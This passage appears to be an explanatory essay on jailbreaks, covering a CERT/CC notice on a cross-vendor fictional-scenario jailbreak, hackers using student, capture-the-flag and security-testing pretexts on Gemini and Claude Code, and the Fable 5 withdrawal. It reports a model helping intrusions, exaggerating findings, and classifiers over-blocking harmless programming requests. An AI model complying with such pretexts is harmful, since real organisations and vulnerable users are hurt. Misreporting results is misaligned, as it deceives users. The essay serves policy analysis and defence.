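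By November 2023, OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5, and the average success rate of these prompts had fallen from 68.5% to 10.3%. Shen and colleagues suspected a new, undisclosed safeguard, because the updated model refused even simple arithmetic when the request included one of the old prompts. Such a safeguard detects the prompt's framing rather than harmful content, as Claude v1.3 seemed to do in experiments by Wei and colleagues. Rewording the prompts partly restored their success rate.

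The collection is now mainly of historical interest. Even for 2023, it records what people posted but doesn't show how many others used the prompts, or what for.

### A fictional scenario that worked on eight vendors' products

Security researchers normally report a software flaw privately, give the maker time to fix it, and then publish a notice. In April 2025, a jailbreak that used a fictional scenario went through this process, and the CERT Coordination Center published the notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The centre, part of Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates such disclosures, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors the notices.

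The centre lists products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and X as affected. A different jailbreak, reported at the same time, worked on all of these except Meta's. Nearly the same wording worked across vendors, which the centre takes as a sign of a shared weakness. That seems right, since these companies train their models on similar text and use similar methods to teach them to refuse.

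The centre contacted most of the vendors on 6 March, seven weeks before it published. According to its notice, various vendors sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. But the vendor entries include only one statement, from DeepSeek, and list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and X as not having sent one. Readers therefore can't tell which vendors fixed which jailbreaks, or whether they did so by changing the model or adding a filter.

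DeepSeek accepted that the report described a jailbreak but denied that it revealed a design flaw in its system. The example had apparently included what looked like leaked internal settings, and DeepSeek replied that the model had made them up. Abbas and Xu likewise concluded that Llama had made up the system details it gave to a supposed developer.

The centre rated both jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but warned that a motivated attacker could use them to get help with weapons, drugs or malware. The notice is fair evidence that one fictional scenario could get past most large vendors' safeguards in early 2025, but it doesn't give success rates or model versions, or assess the quality of the harmful answers.

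### Spies who claimed to be students, contestants and testers

In November 2025, the *AI Threat Tracker* from Google's Threat Intelligence Group described two cases of users lying to a model about their purpose. In one, a hacker linked to China asked Gemini, Google's model, for help breaking into a system, and Gemini refused. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, where security students break into practice systems, and Gemini helped. The hacker kept using this excuse for other work.

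An Iranian group deceived Gemini by claiming that its members were students working on a university project or paper. While asking for help with a script, the group pasted in an encryption key and the address of the server that controlled its malware. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign.

Google doesn't say whether a filter or the model's own training produced the first refusals. In both cases, the hackers made the claim after a refusal, which is some evidence that the claim mattered, but they may also have changed the request at the same time.

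Anthropic published a more serious case in the same month. In September 2025 it noticed that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing. They also divided the operation into tasks that each looked harmless, as Glukhov and colleagues had described in theory. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that the group got into a small number of its targets.

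Claude's trained refusal didn't stop the campaign. Anthropic eventually detected it because the activity went on for so long, then spent about ten days mapping it, banning accounts and warning the targets. Claude also hindered the group by exaggerating its findings and sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work. Experimenters have measured a similar gap between a model not refusing and giving a usable answer, but here the attackers had to discover the errors themselves.

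Several outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had left out the technical traces, such as server addresses, that would let others confirm its account. Anthropic also has an incentive to present the case as evidence that its model is powerful and its monitoring works. But it had to admit that its product had helped attack real organisations, so the report is hard to dismiss as advertising.

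In February 2026, Google reported that the Chinese group APT31 had given Gemini the role of a security expert and an invented scenario while looking for weaknesses in specific American targets. This attack combined a role with a false premise. The published remedy was again action against the accounts, which Google disabled.

In all four cases, the attackers needed many exchanges to get anything done, which gave the company time to notice a pattern that no single message revealed. An attacker who needs only one answer gives the company far less evidence to detect.

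### Fictional pretexts in court complaints

Some people who use a fictional pretext are in danger themselves. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in a California court (Raine v. OpenAI). They allege that ChatGPT had harmful conversations with their son after he presented some of his requests as material for fiction, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm without triggering any intervention. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that he broke its terms by getting around its safeguards and that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help many times.

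These are claims by the two sides, and each quotes the parts of the conversations that support it. If the parents are right about the flags, the detection worked and the failure came afterward. A provider can't treat such a user as it would a spy, because banning the account may cut off someone who needs help. Giving specifics could seriously harm a vulnerable user, and a real novelist would lose little without them.

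### Claude Fable 5: from release to withdrawal

The most consequential jailbreak report so far did not involve a criminal. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive security programme.

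On the day Fable 5 was released, Davies of UK AISI wrote that his team had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the team's jailbreak sometimes worked on tasks with several steps. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak. Wheatley (2026), in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, at first connected the government's later action with these tests, but also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon had raised the alarm.

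Anthropic has since confirmed that Amazon's report led to the order. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. According to the Journal, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary and other officials about it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the White House then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined.

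The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It used export controls, which normally restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A script that Willison (2026) had set to greet Fable 5 about once a minute stopped getting replies at 9:59 that evening.

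The action surprised many people because the administration had chosen light regulation only ten days before. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the executive order on testing advanced models, issued that month, was voluntary and deliberately avoided a licensing system.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the order in a letter to Amodei that Reuters obtained. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), published in the Miami Herald. As negotiations began on 15 June, the government wanted assurances that nobody could use the models to harm the United States, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

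Taken literally, this would require safeguards that no one can bypass. Axios, as quoted by Willison, listed making the models impossible to jailbreak as one way to resolve the dispute, but added that this might not be achievable. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no provider can currently promise perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and warned that withdrawing models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

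UK AISI has broken every system it tested, which supports Anthropic's position that such a promise is impossible. But this doesn't settle whether Fable 5 should have stayed available, which depends on how much of its hidden ability the Amazon technique released. A government could accept imperfect filters on ordinary models and still ask for more from Fable 5, because its hidden abilities are rare and without its safeguards it is essentially Mythos 5.

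Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight of the other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

This is good evidence that Amazon's particular results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique. Anthropic described the flaws as simple, and a test made of simple flaws can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. The result would have been more worrying if the same requests had worked on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Someone would have to try the technique on harder code to rule that out, and Anthropic's account describes no such test.

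Anthropic also says that a bypass of its filters isn't necessarily dangerous, because it deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. This creates a wide buffer, which it calls a safety margin, that a harmful request has to get through before it succeeds. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it believes Amazon's researchers got into the margin but not past it.

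A wide margin makes minor bypasses more common, because the safeguards block more requests, and it makes each bypass less alarming. A government official who hears only that someone has got round the safeguards can't tell whether the bypass is minor or serious. But the company decides which bypasses count as minor, and it had an interest in restoring its product. This is a good reason for the severity scale that Anthropic began to draft with Amazon, Microsoft and Google after the dispute. Its criteria resemble those that the Frontier Model Forum proposed later, and include how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon report would score low on the capability it gives an attacker.

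Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Anthropic gave a copy of the report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who says the company didn't pay her. In the passages Willison quotes, she writes that the researchers asked for fixes to insecure code, then worked by hand to turn the output into tests of those fixes. She considers this the daily work of defenders, not a bypass. She thinks Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

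CyberScoop reported that dozens of experts signed an open letter asking for an end to the controls. It also quoted Senator Warner, who questioned whether the order was motivated by security or by hostility to Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Sacks had denied that the order was linked to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government and thought the matter would be easy to resolve.

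The government's case is harder to judge because officials published so little of it. In its first statement, Anthropic complained that the order gave no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence. The statement described the discovery of a few minor flaws but omitted the exploit demonstration, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June. Officials also had the UK results, which pointed to a broader weakness than Amazon's did.

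### The terms of the return

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that officials had promised to lift the remaining restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns. Officials lifted them on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. None of the published terms requires safeguards to be impossible to bypass. Anthropic also promised earlier access to new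 models and their safeguards, and computing power for the government's tests. It opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Requests it flags go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The 99% figure covers only that technique, not variations on it. Anthropic says, without giving figures, that US government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

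The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, as the security experts had predicted. Anthropic doesn't say how many more. After the return, Moussouris argued that oversensitive safeguards leave defenders with a growing backlog of flaws, because the flaws exist whether or not a model is allowed to look for them. The argument is strongest for flaws that attackers can find by other means. If only Mythos 5 could find a flaw, blocking the search would slow attackers down too.

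### A purpose that may be true

A false-premise attack needs an untrue claim, and it is hard to find one in the Amazon case. The researchers asked for repairs to code that really was insecure, and the repairs were real. They didn't mention that they were testing Anthropic's safeguards, but most people don't explain their requests to a chatbot, and the researchers didn't invent a false motive.

Whether it was a jailbreak depends on the definition. The safeguards blocked one request but allowed another that led to similar information, which is a bypass under Anthropic's broad definition. Anthropic accepts this and calls the bypass minor. Moussouris doesn't consider it a bypass because she thinks the model should help with such work in any case. They agree on nearly all the facts but disagree about what the safeguards should have blocked.

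Explaining a security hole in software so that someone can fix it can also help them exploit it elsewhere, just as a locksmith who explains what is wrong with a customer's lock helps that customer open every other lock of that model on the street. The customer may sincerely want the repair and also intend to break into other houses. The risk is much larger with software because thousands of organisations may run the same program, and a test that proves a hole is closed on one computer can show that it is open on another.

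A better lie detector wouldn't help with such a request, because the request contains no lie. As in the example of dishonest locksmiths, the provider has to weigh the answer's benefit and harm, given the mix of people asking. A filter can change which answers reach users, but to change the mix of people asking, the provider has to find out who they are.

### Checking the person instead of the claim

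Verified-access programmes replace a user's typed claim with an identity that someone has checked. Project Glasswing is a strict version, in which Anthropic chooses the organisations that may use Mythos 5. OpenAI started a broader programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity and companies can apply for their whole team, after which the models refuse fewer of their security requests.

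As the Fable 5 controls ended, a small group of American security firms got Mythos 5 back several days before the public got Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. This order suggests that the government gave more weight to users' identities than to the strength of the safeguards.

The same episode showed how little providers know about their other users. A company that checked every user's identity could have kept the service running for Americans, but it would have had to ask hundreds of millions of people for their documents. Few of them would have benefited, since most never ask for help with software vulnerabilities.

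Results from these programmes are scarce. In its account of the return, Anthropic doesn't say how many organisations have Mythos 5, how many flaws they have fixed with it, or whether anyone has misused it. Without this information, the case for verified access rests on the plausible assumption that a security firm with a contract and a reputation is less likely to attack people than an anonymous user.

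The assumption leaves out many honest people. Independent researchers find a good share of software flaws, and volunteers maintain much of the world's free software, often without an employer who could vouch for them. For this reason, Moussouris wants defenders to get broad access as quickly as possible. But a programme that admits more people has to spend less on checking each one, which makes its checks easier to fool.

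Even a careful check of who holds an account can't show how the account will be used. An employee can turn against the firm, and a thief can steal the password, so the provider still has to monitor verified accounts. But the check does make lying harder. The spies in Anthropic's 2025 case only had to say that they worked for a security firm. If access had required verification, they would have had to take over a real firm's account, get a job at a real firm or set up a convincing firm of their own.
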